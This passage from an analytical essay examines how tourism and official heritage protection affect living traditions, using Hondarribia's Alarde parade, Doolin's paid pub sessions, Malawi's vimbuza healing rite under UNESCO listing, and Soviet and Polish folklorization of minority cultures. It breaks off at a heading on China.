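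Later fieldwork in Ireland gives some support to both MacCannell and Boorstin. Kaul's *The limits of commodification in traditional Irish music sessions* (2007) describes fourteen months in Doolin, a village in County Clare famous for its pub music. Almost all the tourists he talked to were disappointed if they found out that the pubs pay the musicians, as MacCannell would have predicted. But at a theme park in the same county, singers at medieval banquets in a castle used to perform "Danny Boy" in Irish, and the diners kept asking why nobody sang it, so the singers had to go back to English. These diners sound more like Boorstin's tourists. Kaul also mentions a tour group in Bali guided by the anthropologist Edward Bruner. The group enjoyed a less accurate dance in an intimate setting more than an accurate one in a hotel with several hundred other tourists. Bruner concluded that they simply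 wanted a good performance.

If most visitors are content with a show, the hosts can keep the rest of their lives private, and what Boorstin calls quarantine may suit them rather well. But visitors who insist on the real thing will be satisfied with a show only if they mistake it for a back region, where the hosts live when they aren't performing. The hosts must then either let these visitors in or deceive them.

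### The order to repeat the Alarde

Hondarribia, or Fuenterrabía in Spanish, is an old walled town on Spain's border with France. Every 8 September it holds a parade called the Alarde, in which sixteen companies march, organized by neighbourhood and each under its own captain. According to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Hondarribia*, an *alarde* was originally the parade that closed the yearly manoeuvres of a Basque town's militia. Hondarribia later revived its own to commemorate the French siege of 1638 and give thanks to the Virgin of Guadalupe. The parade's purpose had therefore already changed before tourists took an interest in it.

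*Cultural "Authenticity"*, an essay from Cultural Survival, an organization that supports Indigenous peoples, retells Greenwood's account of the Alarde. The townspeople performed this ritual for themselves, inside the walls, to recall a time when they had stood together despite class divisions and personal quarrels. The Ministry of Information and Tourism put it on a list of tourist events because it was picturesque. Outsiders could not see much in the cramped medieval streets, so the ministry ordered the town to repeat the ceremony for more people to watch, which "effectively killed the Alarde". Nearly everyone felt they had lost something of great value, though nobody could quite put it into words.

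Other versions are vaguer about who gave the order. The NEXT's *The Alarde* quotes a 1992 summary in which unnamed "authorities" called for two performances on the same day. The local participants then lost interest, and the municipal government considered paying them to take part. The two versions are consistent if the ministry gave the order and the municipal government had to deal with the loss of interest. Neither gives a year, but the order must predate 1977, when Greenwood published his account.

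The extra performance probably did so much damage because of the reason for it. Marching twice can't be fatal in itself, since the present-day festival has one parade in the morning and another in the afternoon. But a town that marches to honour its ancestors and keep a vow to the Virgin has no need to march again for people who had a bad view. The second performance was for the spectators, and it showed the marchers that the government thought the first one was too. The marchers also had no say in the decision. In terms of the four tests, the town lost purpose and control over change at the same moment. The idea of paying people to march would have made this worse, much as guests at a christening would be puzzled to be paid for attending.

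Greenwood generalized from the case that tourism sells culture as a commodity and leaves it, in his words as Wilson quotes them, "meaningless to the people who once believed in it". He took a softer line in a passage reproduced in Vagablogging's *Davydd J. Greenwood on the complexities inherent in cross-cultural tourism*, asking whether tourism is really destroying cultural values or whether they are changing once again while anthropologists disapprove or fail to understand. "Some of what we see as destruction is construction", he writes, and it is hard to decide which is which. He still thought it "mindless and cruel" to accept all change as good.

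### The fight over women soldiers

Each year a few young women marched in the parade as *cantineras*, representing the women who brought supplies to the soldiers, while other women applauded from the pavement. When 26 women joined the march in 1996, people insulted and beat them, according to a 25th-anniversary account in the Basque magazine Argia. Women also marched as soldiers in the neighbouring town of Irun, which has its own Alarde. *Las mujeres y los Alardes de Hondarribia e Irún* (1997) describes them arriving in red berets and black jackets, with shotguns on their shoulders and about fifty men beside them, to shouts of "Fuera!" ("Out!").

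Courts ruled that the town councils, which organized the parades at the time, had violated the constitutional principle of equality by turning the women away. In Hondarribia, a complaint to the Ararteko, the Basque ombudsman, shows that by 2006 a private association was running the parade and still did not admit women on equal terms. The complainants wanted the council to take the event back and open it to everyone.

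Supporters of a mixed parade formed their own company, Jaizkibel, in which women and men march together as soldiers. It parades on the same day as the traditional companies but separately, and people along the route still jeer at it. In September 2025, according to Orain's *Jaizkibel Company has begun its journey*, it was the only company at the meeting point in the town square, and the traditional parade sent only its cantineras.

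A few weeks later, on 2 October 2025, the council, Jaizkibel and HAOSE (the association that promotes the traditional Alarde) agreed to look for a solution with a mediator, the Baketik Foundation. HAOSE withdrew after the council had held two meetings with each group, according to the council's account in Orain's *Hondarribia's exclusionary Alarde leaves the process of dialogue to resolve the conflict*. The council announced the withdrawal in August 2026, shortly before that year's parade.

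HAOSE replied the next day that it had already left in February, and asked why the council had waited so long to say so. In Orain's *The traditional Alarde of Hondarribia accuses the City Council of "polarizing attitudes"*, HAOSE complains of "empty words" at the two meetings it attended and says it learned from another source that the council was running a second consultation at the same time.

According to the 1992 summary, the marchers had lost interest in the Alarde once it became a show, but their successors still want to march. In the statements that Orain reports, neither side argues about tourists or money. HAOSE wants to carry on the parade as its members received it, while Jaizkibel's members want women to have an equal part in their town's main festival. Argia reports that some younger people from the circle around the traditional Alarde also set up an association, Guztion Alardea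 ("everyone's Alarde"), which has passed on requests to take part as soldiers as well as cantineras.

The two sides are fighting about control. HAOSE proposes that they "agree on the discrepancy" and share out the routes and timetables on the day. Jaizkibel asks to become one more company in a single Alarde. Either arrangement would let everyone march, but under HAOSE's the traditional companies would never have to accept women soldiers as part of their own parade. The sides don't divide neatly by sex, since some women have organized in defence of the traditional parade. Greenwood describes a conflict between a ministry and a town, but the later dispute shows that the town was never a single party, and that a ritual can return to local control without settling which locals control it.

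The beatings in 1996 and the jeering since make it hard to argue that the Alarde is meaningless to the people of Hondarribia.

Greenwood may still have been right about the years he described. The parade used to celebrate the town's unity but now divides the town, so the meaning he thought people had lost may never have returned. The conflict may even have given the parade a new meaning, because people can come to see a custom as worth defending when somebody wants to change it. Their grandchildren's feelings about the parade might not have consoled the men who lost interest after the order to repeat it.

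### Cohen's reply

The sociologist Erik Cohen made a more general objection in *Authenticity and commoditization in tourism* (1988). He defined commoditization (now usually called commodification) as the process by which people come to value things and activities mainly for what they can be traded for. Cohen argued that this does not necessarily destroy a practice's meaning, and may instead change it or add new meanings to the old ones.

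Cohen also treated authenticity as something people negotiate. How strictly they judge it depends on the kind of experience they want, so a dance that disappoints a specialist may delight someone on a beach holiday. Something plainly new can also come to seem authentic over time, which he called "emergent authenticity". Tourists think the Irish pub session, for example, is an ancient custom, but before the 1960s people mostly played this music in kitchens, at house parties and in dance halls. According to Kaul, emigrants in places like London moved to the pub because playing in their flats disturbed the neighbours, and pub sessions became common in Ireland itself only after the Second World War.

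Cohen claims only that commodification does not *necessarily* destroy meaning, so one practice that stayed meaningful after being commodified would prove him right, even if most others suffered badly. A practice can also gain a new meaning without keeping its old one. If a healing dance becomes a source of regional pride, it benefits the people who take pride in it but may not help the sick.

Most researchers have nonetheless moved closer to his view. *A Review of Authenticity Research in Tourism* covers 458 articles from tourism journals and finds that 85 per cent of them treat authenticity at least partly as something people construct. The figure is probably too high, because the reviewers put most articles about tourists' perceptions in this group if the articles stated no approach. It also measures how scholars use the word, so it is little evidence of how dancers are faring.

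### Vodou in Haiti and Black clubs in Bermuda

Cultural Survival contrasts the Alarde with two happier cases. In Haiti, Suze Mathieu compared rural vodou ceremonies with the vodou dances that urban troupes perform for tourists and other city audiences. A rural ceremony may involve hundreds of people and develop slowly and subtly over many hours. The stage version has to be short, with obvious or even exaggerated cues, because the audience doesn't know what to look for. The urban impresarios have developed their own choreography and costumes to suit these performances.

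The paid shows had not replaced the rural ceremonies, which remained overwhelmingly religious and communal even though foreigners sponsored some of them. Influence ran from the countryside to the city, where the troupes continued to draw on rural practice and their leaders apparently cared about conveying some of its meaning and beauty.

In MacCannell's terms, the urban show is a front region, and it may even protect the back region, because a visitor who has seen vodou dancing in the capital has less reason to look for a ceremony in a village. It is uncertain whether this happened in Haiti. Cultural Survival says only that the two forms coexisted without apparent conflict "for the moment at least".

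Frank Manning studied Black clubs in Bermuda. They grew out of friendly societies, whose members helped one another in need, and became fairly opulent places of recreation where members could show off a proud and sophisticated way of life. Much of the money came from tourism, and meeting tourists also influenced the members' tastes. Manning thought tourism had stimulated both economic growth and cultural pride. He attributed this partly to careful government planning, fairly relaxed race relations, and the fact that Black Bermudians did not see themselves as the tourists' servants.

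The Bermudian case is weaker evidence about staging than it first appears, because the clubs relied partly on money that tourists brought to the island, which is different from performing for them. It shows that tourism can pay for a practice without turning it into a show. Some friendly-society members may have missed the older emphasis on mutual aid, but the clubs were plainly more than display to the people who used them.

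### Paid music in Doolin

Doolin is a closer comparison with the Alarde because tourists are in the room during its music sessions. In a session, three or more musicians sit round a pub table, facing one another rather than the audience. They play jigs, reels and slow airs, and may expect a song from anyone who can sing. Kaul and his wife found that once people knew they could sing, singing became an obligation as well as a privilege. Learners listen to older players and get a turn at leading a set of tunes.

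Musicians in Doolin have always received something for playing, usually food, drink or a few pounds. When crowds began to arrive during the folk revival of the 1960s, some players looked for quieter pubs. The publicans, who had come to depend on music to fill their pubs, began paying a few musicians to start a session at a fixed time. Today a publican normally hires one musician for a weekly night, and that musician chooses two or three others. In summer all three pubs hold a paid session every night, generally with amplification. By November the publicans pay only at weekends.

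Kaul describes a triangle in which publicans pay the musicians, tourists buy drink from the publicans, and the musicians play to the tourists. Tourists don't pay the musicians directly or pay at the door. The publican pays to have music but has almost no say over what it is. Musicians can hand the lead to a visitor, send a substitute without telling the publican, or quit if he annoys them, and they quit more often than publicans fire them. Twice in fourteen months, no musicians came to a session, and the publican frantically phoned around the village for somebody else.

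Many of the musicians told Kaul that they preferred tourists to an audience of locals, because tourists were more appreciative. Some kept a day job so that playing music would not become work. Most were much less troubled by the money than by the possibility that people would stop observing the etiquette of the session, under which good players make room for weaker ones.

On this evidence the sessions pass all four tests, though transmission should be monitored. Paying three or four players was originally meant to attract others, but fewer travelling musicians now come to the area, and on some nights nobody else joins in. The paid players may still enjoy those nights, but a learner has fewer people to learn from.

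The musicians in the pubs have avoided the constraints of the medieval banquets. One banquet performer describes "a very set programme" that has to fit a fixed time, and he finds the music "totally cliché". He has the same kind of skills as the players in Doolin and perhaps some of the same listeners, but he can't decide on the night to play something else.

Kaul uses this contrast to separate commercialization, in which money enters an activity, from commodification in a narrow sense, in which producers lose control of the activity because the price has become what matters. He concludes that the sessions are commercial but not commodified. The distinction is useful, but it makes one of his claims hard to test. If commodification includes losing control by definition, fieldwork could never find a commodified session whose musicians still had control. His more modest finding, that musicians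 in Doolin have taken regular pay for years and still run the music themselves, is the one that matters.

### What seems to separate the cases

Whether performers are paid does not reliably predict whether tourism harms a tradition. Musicians in Doolin take money and their music remains healthy, while in Hondarribia the harm came before anyone had decided to pay the marchers. Cultural Survival also rejects the popular claims that mass tourism is always more destructive than elite tourism and that foreign-run businesses are always worse for local people than domestic ones.

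It seems to matter whether performers can refuse or change what visitors ask for. A fiddler in Doolin can walk out and play in another pub, but the marchers in Hondarribia faced a government order, and the banquet singers have a script. It also seems to matter whether people have occasions of their own, apart from the visitors. Haitians had the rural ceremonies, and Doolin has a long winter with hardly any tourists. The Alarde takes place on one day a year in one set of streets, so the town had no separate Alarde for itself once the ministry had claimed it as a spectacle.

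The two conditions probably reinforce each other, because refusing is easier for people who have somewhere else to play. Causation could also run the other way. Perhaps Doolin's musicians kept control because the village's musical tradition was already unusually strong, and publicans needed the musicians more than the musicians needed any one pub. If so, a weaker tradition might not survive, however much freedom its performers had.

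A handful of cases cannot settle this question. Researchers wrote about these cases because they were striking, and they would be less likely to write about a ritual that tourism changed slightly and few people cared about. *Anthropology of Tourism* (2001), a review of the field, reports studies in which tourism made local traditions meaningless and others in which it made them more significant, but this does not show how common either outcome is. Nobody measured what the practices meant to people before the tourists came. In Bermuda, Manning named several favourable conditions that were present together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Wilson adds that local people may judge the effects of tourism differently from a visiting anthropologist, and that groups within one community may disagree.

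The answer also depends on when the ritual is observed. Someone who left Hondarribia after the order to repeat the parade could reasonably have reported that the ritual was dead, but someone who arrived in 1996 would have seen people beating their neighbours over who was allowed to march in it.

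## Why can official heritage protection change the practice it protects?

The ministry that ordered Hondarribia to repeat its parade wanted to promote tourism. Heritage officials, by contrast, are responsible for keeping rituals alive, and since 2003 they have had an international treaty to guide them, UNESCO's Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage. The treaty had 185 member states in June 2026, according to the ICH NGO Forum (2026), a network of non-governmental organizations in this field. Folklorists who have studied its effects report that protection tends to change a practice, though they differ on how much harm this does. Hafstein made the strongest claim, writing that protection had itself become the main danger to one healing rite in Malawi.

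### What the treaty promises

UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) contain the treaty and the rules for applying it. The treaty defines intangible cultural heritage as the practices, expressions, knowledge, skills, and associated objects and places that communities "recognize as part of their cultural heritage", so in principle the people concerned decide what counts. It covers only heritage compatible with human rights, which would rule out some customs of public rebuke.

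The definition adds that such heritage is "constantly recreated by communities and groups in response to their environment". The potlatch hosts did this when they began giving away sewing machines. Safeguarding therefore means keeping a practice viable, even if people no longer do it as their grandparents did. This includes teaching or reviving the practice as well as recording and promoting it.

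The drafters also avoided the word "authenticity", because it had caused trouble under an earlier treaty. Hafstein explains that experts judging monuments for UNESCO's World Heritage List, which dates from 1972, looked mainly for original materials. European conservators had devised this test in the 1960s for stone buildings. It works badly where people build in materials that rot, or where they stay connected to the past through skills and performances. Correcting this European bias was one of the political reasons for a second treaty. In 2015 the committee that runs the new treaty adopted ethical principles under which authenticity should not be a concern or an obstacle in safeguarding.

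This is consistent with the clause on recreation, because a practice that people constantly recreate has no original state to compare it with. But UNESCO's rules on publicity return to the old worry by urging everyone involved not to "de-contextualize or denaturalize" a practice, which implies that it has a natural state. Three paragraphs later, UNESCO encourages governments to support festivals, exhibitions, contests and community associations. Officials can try to follow both recommendations, but staging a ritual at a festival almost always gives it a new context.

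Control over change is also divided between communities and states. Communities recognize their heritage, but states draw up the inventories, appoint the responsible bodies and submit nominations to a committee of 24 states. A government can therefore nominate the arts of a people it is in conflict with, as China has done with Uyghur arts. Under UNESCO's rules on publicity, states and others "are encouraged" to obtain the community's free, prior and informed consent, whereas American museums are now required to obtain it.

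### What is on the lists

The treaty has two lists and a register. The 2025 figures below come from *UNESCO adds 67 new elements to the intangible cultural heritage lists* (2025) by EAFF, an association of folklore festivals. The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026).

| List | Purpose | Added in New Delhi, December 2025 | Added in Xiamen, December 2026 |
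|---|---|---|---|
| Representative List | To make heritage more visible and encourage dialogue | 53, plus 2 moved from the urgent list | 56, plus 1 moved from the urgent list |
| List in Need of Urgent Safeguarding | To protect practices at risk | 11 | 3 |
| Register of Good Safeguarding Practices | To share programmes that others could copy | 1 | None |

After the Xiamen session, the lists contained 903 elements in 161 countries, up from 849 elements a year earlier. The new elements include Chinese cuisine, road tennis from Barbados and Singeli music from Tanzania. The total rose by 54 rather than 60 because one entry, from Brazil, only moved from one list to another, and five others extended existing entries. Xu and Xu (2026) report the extensions in *联合国教科文组织第21届非遗大会在福建厦门闭幕*, a Chinese report on the session, and add that 18 of the nominations came from several countries jointly, twice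 as many as the year before.

Since a rule change in the 2024 cycle, countries have been able to extend existing entries. The Tokyo National Research Institute for Cultural Properties' *Observation of the Twentieth Session of the Intergovernmental Committee* gives the example of *washi*, Japanese handmade paper. The entry covered three local kinds of paper until 2025, when the committee added a fourth, from Echizen, without increasing Japan's total of 23 entries. In practice Japan can propose a new element only every other year, but it can extend existing ones without limit. This gives a government a reason to attach a local craft to a national entry, even if the craftspeople would rather have their own.

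Governments also report on how listed practices are faring. In June 2026 the member states provisionally approved a single global reporting system. UNESCO (2026) then told them in a circular letter to submit their next reports by 30 June 2027, on new forms with far fewer questions. Having every state report at the same time should make comparison easier, but the shorter forms may yield less evidence about whether anyone still carries on the listed practices.

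In these two sessions, the Representative List gained 109 nominations or extensions and the urgent list gained 14. The folklorist Lisa Gilman (2022), in *'Our Culture is dying'*, points out that only the urgent list is explicitly meant to save anything. She distinguishes between safeguarding, which a community does for itself, and representation, which it does to show outsiders who it is. A community may badly want to keep a practice that it would never choose to show outsiders.

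### How a practice becomes a representation of itself

Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett, who argued that museums make ethnographic objects by detaching them, later made a similar argument about heritage. In *Destination Culture* (1998) she wrote that buildings, technologies and ways of life gain a second life as "representations of themselves" when people turn them into heritage. A simple example would be a closed coal mine that reopens with former miners as guides, where visitors pay for an account of what mining was like.

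The mine is a simple case because its first life was already over. Officials can also declare a practice heritage while people are still using it, and then its first and second lives go on side by side. Kirshenblatt-Gimblett's thesis does not settle whether the second life will displace the first. Hafstein tries to show how it could, through changes in who is responsible for the practice, where people perform it, how long it lasts and how they see it.

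Before a practice can be officially protected, somebody has to decide where the "element" begins and ends. Gilman met this problem in Malawi, where people had been telling her since 1995 that their culture was dying. When she asked what they feared losing, they talked about language, initiation, marriage and funeral procedures, eating together and respect for elders. They were more likely to complain about children watching American or Nigerian television than about the loss of dancing. A village headman, Mr Mwakasungula, told her that nobody could single out one part of culture as more important than another. Mr Chipeta, who chaired a Tumbuka language and culture association, complained that the government defined culture "narrowly to be just dancing".

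The people Gilman interviewed value dances mainly because songs and dances teach the young how to behave. But officials can name a dance, film it and put it in a programme, and they can't do the same with a value like respect for elders. The interviews therefore support Bendix's suspicion that what survives as display is a skewed sample of the culture.

Official protection can move responsibility for a practice to new institutions. In the Indian state of Kerala, a national centre opened in 2007 to run the action plan for Kutiyattam, a form of Sanskrit theatre. In Hongtong, China, a safeguarding centre took over many of the tasks that local people had shared in a custom of visiting sacred relatives. The Zafimaniry woodcarvers of Madagascar acquired a coordinating committee and an artisans' association. The treaty calls for such bodies, and they may be useful, since a ministry can negotiate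 with an association but not with several hundred households. But when households shared the work, they had to persuade one another to change the custom, whereas some of those decisions now belong to people with a budget and a plan to fulfil.

These institutions then direct the practice towards **display**, because their standard tools are inventories, competitions, prizes, documentaries, exhibitions and above all festivals. Hafstein proposes as a rule of thumb that "where we have intangible heritage, we will find festivals". He admits exceptions and argues from examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how often the rule holds. UNESCO's advice to support festivals at least makes the rule plausible.

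Festival organizers shorten performances to fit a timetable. Hafstein's best example comes from the folklorist Kyoim Yun, who worked for a decade with people on Cheju Island in South Korea and wrote about their shamans in Foster and Gilman's *UNESCO on the Ground*. After UNESCO listed the island's Yongdung Rite in 2009, organizers brought shamans to a heritage festival in Seoul, which was advertised as a chance to see the rite without the trouble of going to the island. On another occasion, organizers kept asking for cuts until the shamans had twenty minutes in total, which one shaman compared to reducing *Romeo and Juliet* to "Oh Romeo!" and "Oh Juliet!".

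On Cheju, the shamans could still perform the whole rite outside the twenty-minute slot. In Galičnik, however, the shortened wedding now takes place in the village itself as intangible heritage, and local people no longer hold the eight-day version. Heritage status may not have caused this, since a village can give up an eight-day wedding for its own reasons, and without the tourism ministry's support there might be no wedding at all.

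Finally, recognition by outsiders leads people to **see their own custom from outside**, and often to take pride in it. The folklorist Michael Dylan Foster calls this part of the "UNESCO effect". Hafstein illustrates the shared "we" that this produces with his fellow Icelanders. They say that they are Vikings, that they wrestle and that they eat putrefied shark, though none of them is a Viking, very few wrestle and many find the shark disgusting.

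This affects the test of purpose. Pride is a good reason for doing something, and it belongs to the people who feel it. But an Icelander can be proud of traditional wrestling without ever wrestling, whereas nobody can settle a marriage account or cure a patient by being proud that others once did. If pride becomes the main reason for a practice, most of the community can satisfy it by watching others perform.

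### Vimbuza, an illness on a list of dances

Among the Tumbuka of northern Malawi, *vimbuza* means both an illness that spirits cause and the ritual that treats it. Most patients are women with some form of mental illness, who stay for weeks or months in a house run by a healer. Women and children form a circle around the patient and sing to call helping spirits, while men beat the drum rhythm that belongs to each spirit. The patient goes into a trance and dances until the spirits let go. The ritual often takes place at night, and relatives and neighbours may watch, but it is generally closed to outsiders.

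UNESCO proclaimed vimbuza a masterpiece of humanity's heritage in 2005 and moved it to the Representative List in 2008. Gilman found that it seems to have been nominated mainly for convenience. A nomination takes a lot of paperwork, and the culture ministry could use several studies of vimbuza that ethnographers had already written.

The safeguarding plan included some measures that might have helped healers, such as training in intellectual property and workshops on how HIV spreads. But by Gilman's account, most of the plan was aimed at outside audiences, with a festival, a book, broadcasts and museum activities. The ministry set up a national heritage committee, and a new Vimbuza Healers and Dancers Association wrote a code of conduct to counter the bad image that "inappropriate practice" had given the ritual.

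In 2013 Gilman asked people in the region what difference the listing had made. Most had never heard of it, and neither had most of the healers. Ms Kwinika said of the officials, "they just talk", and supposed that anything they were doing must be happening somewhere else. When Gilman explained that vimbuza was now protected heritage, many people thought it an odd choice. Some asked why anyone would want to keep a person sick. Others called vimbuza devil worship or said it kept patients from getting the medical help they needed.

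Several healers told Gilman that if the government wanted to take an interest in vimbuza, it should do so through the Ministry of Health. One healer, Ms Chirwa, was glad of the nomination because without vimbuza the afflicted would "go crazy and die". While she was explaining this, her husband came in to make sure Gilman understood that vimbuza was *matenda* (illness), not *chikhalidwe* (culture). Some healers hoped that UNESCO's recognition would make the authorities take their medicine more seriously.

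They liked the festival much less. Ms Makwakwa pointed out that possessed people are not in control of themselves, so they can't be relied on to dance in the right place, start and stop on time, or behave as a festival audience expects. A healing session may last from two hours to more than twelve, depending on how many spirits there are and how long each one takes, so the festival version can keep to a programme only because no spirits are involved.

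Some of the most enthusiastic supporters of the listing were fundamentalist Christians and medical doctors who opposed the healing. They were happy to see vimbuza honoured as a Malawian dance, provided that it was kept separate from the ritual. The dance alone didn't compete with the doctors' treatments or involve the spirits that worried the Christians.

Both sides could therefore approve of the same listing while hoping for opposite results. The treaty gives "communities" the first say, but the Tumbuka disagree among themselves as sharply as the people of Hondarribia do about their parade. The critics may also have a point, because vimbuza's status as a living practice will not help a patient whose illness a hospital could treat.

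Under the four tests, the ritual and the festival share little beyond the movements and the drumming. People hold the ritual in the healer's house because they want the patient to recover, and she may suffer badly if it fails. The festival performers want to show a tradition to an audience, and the organizers decide when they finish. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether the festival affects the ritual in the healer's house.

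### Did safeguarding put the healing at risk?

Drawing on Gilman's earlier work, Hafstein calls the vimbuza festival a "counter-ritual" that takes away the rite's powers. He writes that safeguarding has become "the single greatest threat to Vimbuza's continued vitality", and that vimbuza was in no danger until officials treated it as heritage.

Gilman's findings do not support such a strong claim. She reports little effect of any kind from the listing on the people she met, and no decline in healing. Most healers had never heard of the programme, so it is unlikely to have been the greatest threat to their work. Before the listing, missionaries had forbidden the ritual under British rule, and UNESCO's own description of it mentions continuing pressure from churches and modern medicine.

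She and Hafstein could both have missed a slow decline, because she did her fieldwork only five years after vimbuza joined the Representative List and neither of them gives figures for healings before and after. In 2022, however, she wrote that neither UNESCO's procedures nor Malawi's approach to conservation had changed significantly since her visit. She also notes that Malawi is unusual, because people in some other places know all about their UNESCO status. The status could have more influence in those places, for good or ill.

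A weaker version of Hafstein's claim is easier to defend. The festival gives Malawians who dislike the healing a way to accept vimbuza without it. If a future government restricted healers, it could point to the festival as proof that it still respected Tumbuka culture, much as Canadian museums could exhibit potlatch masks while the potlatch was a crime. The restriction would cause most of the damage, but the display would make that damage easier to overlook. Fieldworkers have not observed this so far.

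Malawi offers some evidence that official display affects which practices survive. Under Hastings Banda, who ruled from 1964 to 1994, national events featured dances from every district, and similar events continued after him. Gilman writes that these events have helped keep many dances vigorous but also produced "a canon of sorts", and that dances outside it have been less likely to survive. The organizers may have picked the dances that were already most popular. If the events did make a difference, the harm fell on the dances left out, and a study that looks only at listed practices would miss it.

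Gilman proposes separating safeguarding from representation, and displaying only what people are comfortable showing. She considers how this might work for *malipenga*, a dance in which teams of young men in white shorts parody European military marches. Villages already hold malipenga competitions over several days and want the biggest crowd they can get, so tourists would not be much of an intrusion. She still expects problems. Organizers might cut the competitions to a single day, singers might choose songs for strangers instead of neighbours, and most of the money would go to men. The world might also come to think of malipenga as a Tumbuka dance, although the neighbouring Tonga have their own.

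She doubts that even a well-chosen festival would do much about the losses people described to her. Mr Kalolokesya, a retired civil servant, belonged to an organization for reviving the culture of the Ngonde, another people of northern Malawi. She asked him whether its work would keep his own children and grandchildren speaking the language, and he answered that "everything starts at home". His children had grown up in Malawian cities and now lived there or in Europe.

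### Clubs, trademarks and fried potatoes

In Vietnam, protection appears to have brought more people together to sing ca trù, a form of sung poetry. Some clubs already existed when the cultural authorities began investing in their management. The government reported to UNESCO that the number of clubs with regular practices and a growing membership had risen from 20 to 60. Hafstein rightly mentions this as an example of new institutions taking charge of social relations, but a club that meets regularly to practise also gives newcomers a place to learn, much like the Thursday meetings of the invented harvest singers.

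The figure calls for some caution because it comes from a government describing the success of its own policy. It does not show how many members there are, how well they sing or whether they would continue without support. Still, it is closer to a measure of transmission than the usual festival attendance figures. UNESCO moves entries off its urgent list when it judges that a practice has become more viable, so these transfers, such as the Brazilian one in 2026, may be similar evidence.

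Other communities have used heritage status to gain control over their festivals. In the Catalan town of Berga, which holds a fire festival called the Patum, many people had long insisted that neighbouring towns' festivals were copies. UNESCO's recognition strengthened their case, and the town trademarked the festival's name, symbol and image. The town council of Binche in Belgium also sought legal protection against copies and distortions of its carnival. Such measures increase local control over change, but partly at the neighbours' expense, and they fit poorly with UNESCO's principle that exclusivity should not be a concern.

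In 2014 the national union of Belgian fryers collected more than 50,000 signatures to have the *fritkot*, the roadside hut that sells fried potatoes, recognized as heritage. By 2016 all three of the country's language communities had added it to their inventories. Two museums of fried potatoes have opened, and Brussels has held a festival to crown its best hut. The union's president said that Belgians had learned to value the huts only because foreign visitors took an interest in them, which is Hafstein's outside view almost word for word. Yet by the union's count, 95 per cent of Belgians visit a hut at least once a year, presumably most of them just to eat.

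A community can also deliberately keep the display and the practice separate. Gilman cites Foster's study of the Namahage, a Japanese New Year ritual, in which local people found ways to preserve the version they perform for themselves while developing another for tourists. Haiti's urban vodou shows and rural ceremonies coexisted in a similar way.

These groups seem to have had more say than the healers in Malawi. The fryers had a union and customers before their heritage listing, and they campaigned for it themselves. Some of the vimbuza healers learned from a visiting folklorist that their practice had been listed.

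## How do states and courts hold minorities to a fixed picture of their culture?

Governments staged minorities' dances long before UNESCO had any lists. In 1936 the Soviet government appointed Igor Moiseyev, a dancer and choreographer at the Bolshoi Ballet, to found a State Ensemble of Folk Dance of the Peoples of the USSR. According to Shay's *The Spectacularization of Soviet/Russian Folk Dance*, he followed state directives to give the dances of the Russian majority a prominent place and made folk dance far more spectacular. That decade the Soviet republics also began staging festivals of their own national art. *Comrades in Arts* describes these as a real opportunity for a republic to shape its identity, though only in an "officially sanctioned" version.

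Mitrokhin (2025), reviewing a collection of essays on folklore in the western Soviet borderlands, explains why a communist state supported folk dance. Moscow could not govern so many peoples without local helpers. In return, it gave them republics and autonomous regions with limited self-administration, and it supported local languages, crafts and arts. The official formula was "national in form, socialist in content". Local elites could promote costumes and customs as much as they liked, but anyone who began to discuss a separate path for the republic was guilty of "bourgeois nationalism" and risked punishment. In practice, the leaders of the republics often decided what counted as bourgeois nationalism, and they used this power to win concessions for their own people.

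The Latvian artist Jēkabs Bīne misjudged what he could safely say about Latvian ornaments. After the war he helped Latvian craftsmen make stained glass for a Moscow metro station. Shortly before Stalin's death, he argued in public that comparing Latvian ornaments with other ancient ones proved the Latvians' Aryan origin. Colleagues denounced him at once and he lost his public role. His theory came from a neo-pagan movement with links to the far right, so its rejection is hard to regret, but nobody had objected to the ornaments until he explained them this way, and even then the objection was only to his explanation.

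The Polish anthropologist Ewa Klekot calls this kind of policy "folklorize and rule". In *Współczesna sztuka ludowa z perspektywy krytyki postkolonialnej* (2014), she argues that folklore on display hides inequalities by presenting them as differences, and makes the differences harmless by reducing them to aesthetics. A row of fifteen national costumes shows a visitor that fifteen peoples dress differently, but not which of them appoints the others' officials. Klekot also cites the ethnologist Ludwik Stomma, who found that festivals, family rituals, songs, dances, legends and games took up 84 per cent of the seven volumes that the nineteenth-century collector Oskar Kolberg devoted to the region of Mazovia. That left at most 16 per cent for the peasants' work.

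Klekot, who mentions the USSR only briefly, writes mainly about the Polish countryside, where specialists from the city decided what counted as folk. The weavers of Janów Podlaski made rugs they called "folk" for urban buyers, using patterns they had worked out with a trained artist. For their neighbours they wove "their own" rugs, in artificially dyed yarn with designs that imitated factory cloth, because that was what the villagers liked. Under the four tests, weaving the imitation factory rugs has the better claim to be a living practice, though no folk art museum of the time would have collected them.

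### What the performers got out of it

Performers often benefited from these policies. Klekot grants that Polish villagers gained from folklorism while the communist state paid for it. Herzog (2010), in *National in Form and Socialist in Content*, lists material aid and social prestige among the features of Soviet Estonia's folk art system, along with bureaucratic rules and state control.

Performers also used the system for their own purposes. Mitrokhin writes that in Latvia the professional companies danced in Moiseyev's style, which combined ballet technique with ideological requirements, while amateur groups kept to the pre-war repertoire, which they considered truly national. By the 1980s the amateurs, rather than the professionals, had a mass following. Their repertoire was fairly recent, and schools had taught it between the wars as physical and patriotic education. The folklorist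 Ķencis writes that the Soviet system of amateur arts made the later folklore revival possible, and that the revivalists also defined themselves against that system.

In Lithuania this had political consequences. Ethnographers took students, many of them lonely newcomers from the countryside, on expeditions to collect songs, and enthusiasts worked to revive *sutartinės*, a kind of polyphonic singing. They formed a network of groups in the main cities. In 1988 this network became one of the foundations of Sąjūdis, the movement, headed by the musicologist Vytautas Landsbergis, that led Lithuania to independence. The state had paid for some of the expeditions and published the collectors' work. Mitrokhin complains that the essay on Lithuania leaves the size of the folklore movement unclear, so how much it contributed is uncertain. But a government that supports a form of culture it considers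 harmless gives people a legal reason to meet, and it can't be sure what they will discuss.

Poland did worse at passing on its village music. In a volume from the Warsaw gallery Zachęta, the critic Antoni Beksiak estimates that the country has 8,000 to 10,000 song-and-dance ensembles today. Yet the youngest traditional wedding musicians were born in the early 1930s, and he finds no fiddlers after them who mastered mazurka rhythms well enough to represent the style, until a much later revival. Instructors had taught the ensembles arrangements that left out most of what made village music hard to play. State festivals did keep some older musicians active after villagers stopped hiring them.

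### China's singing and dancing minorities

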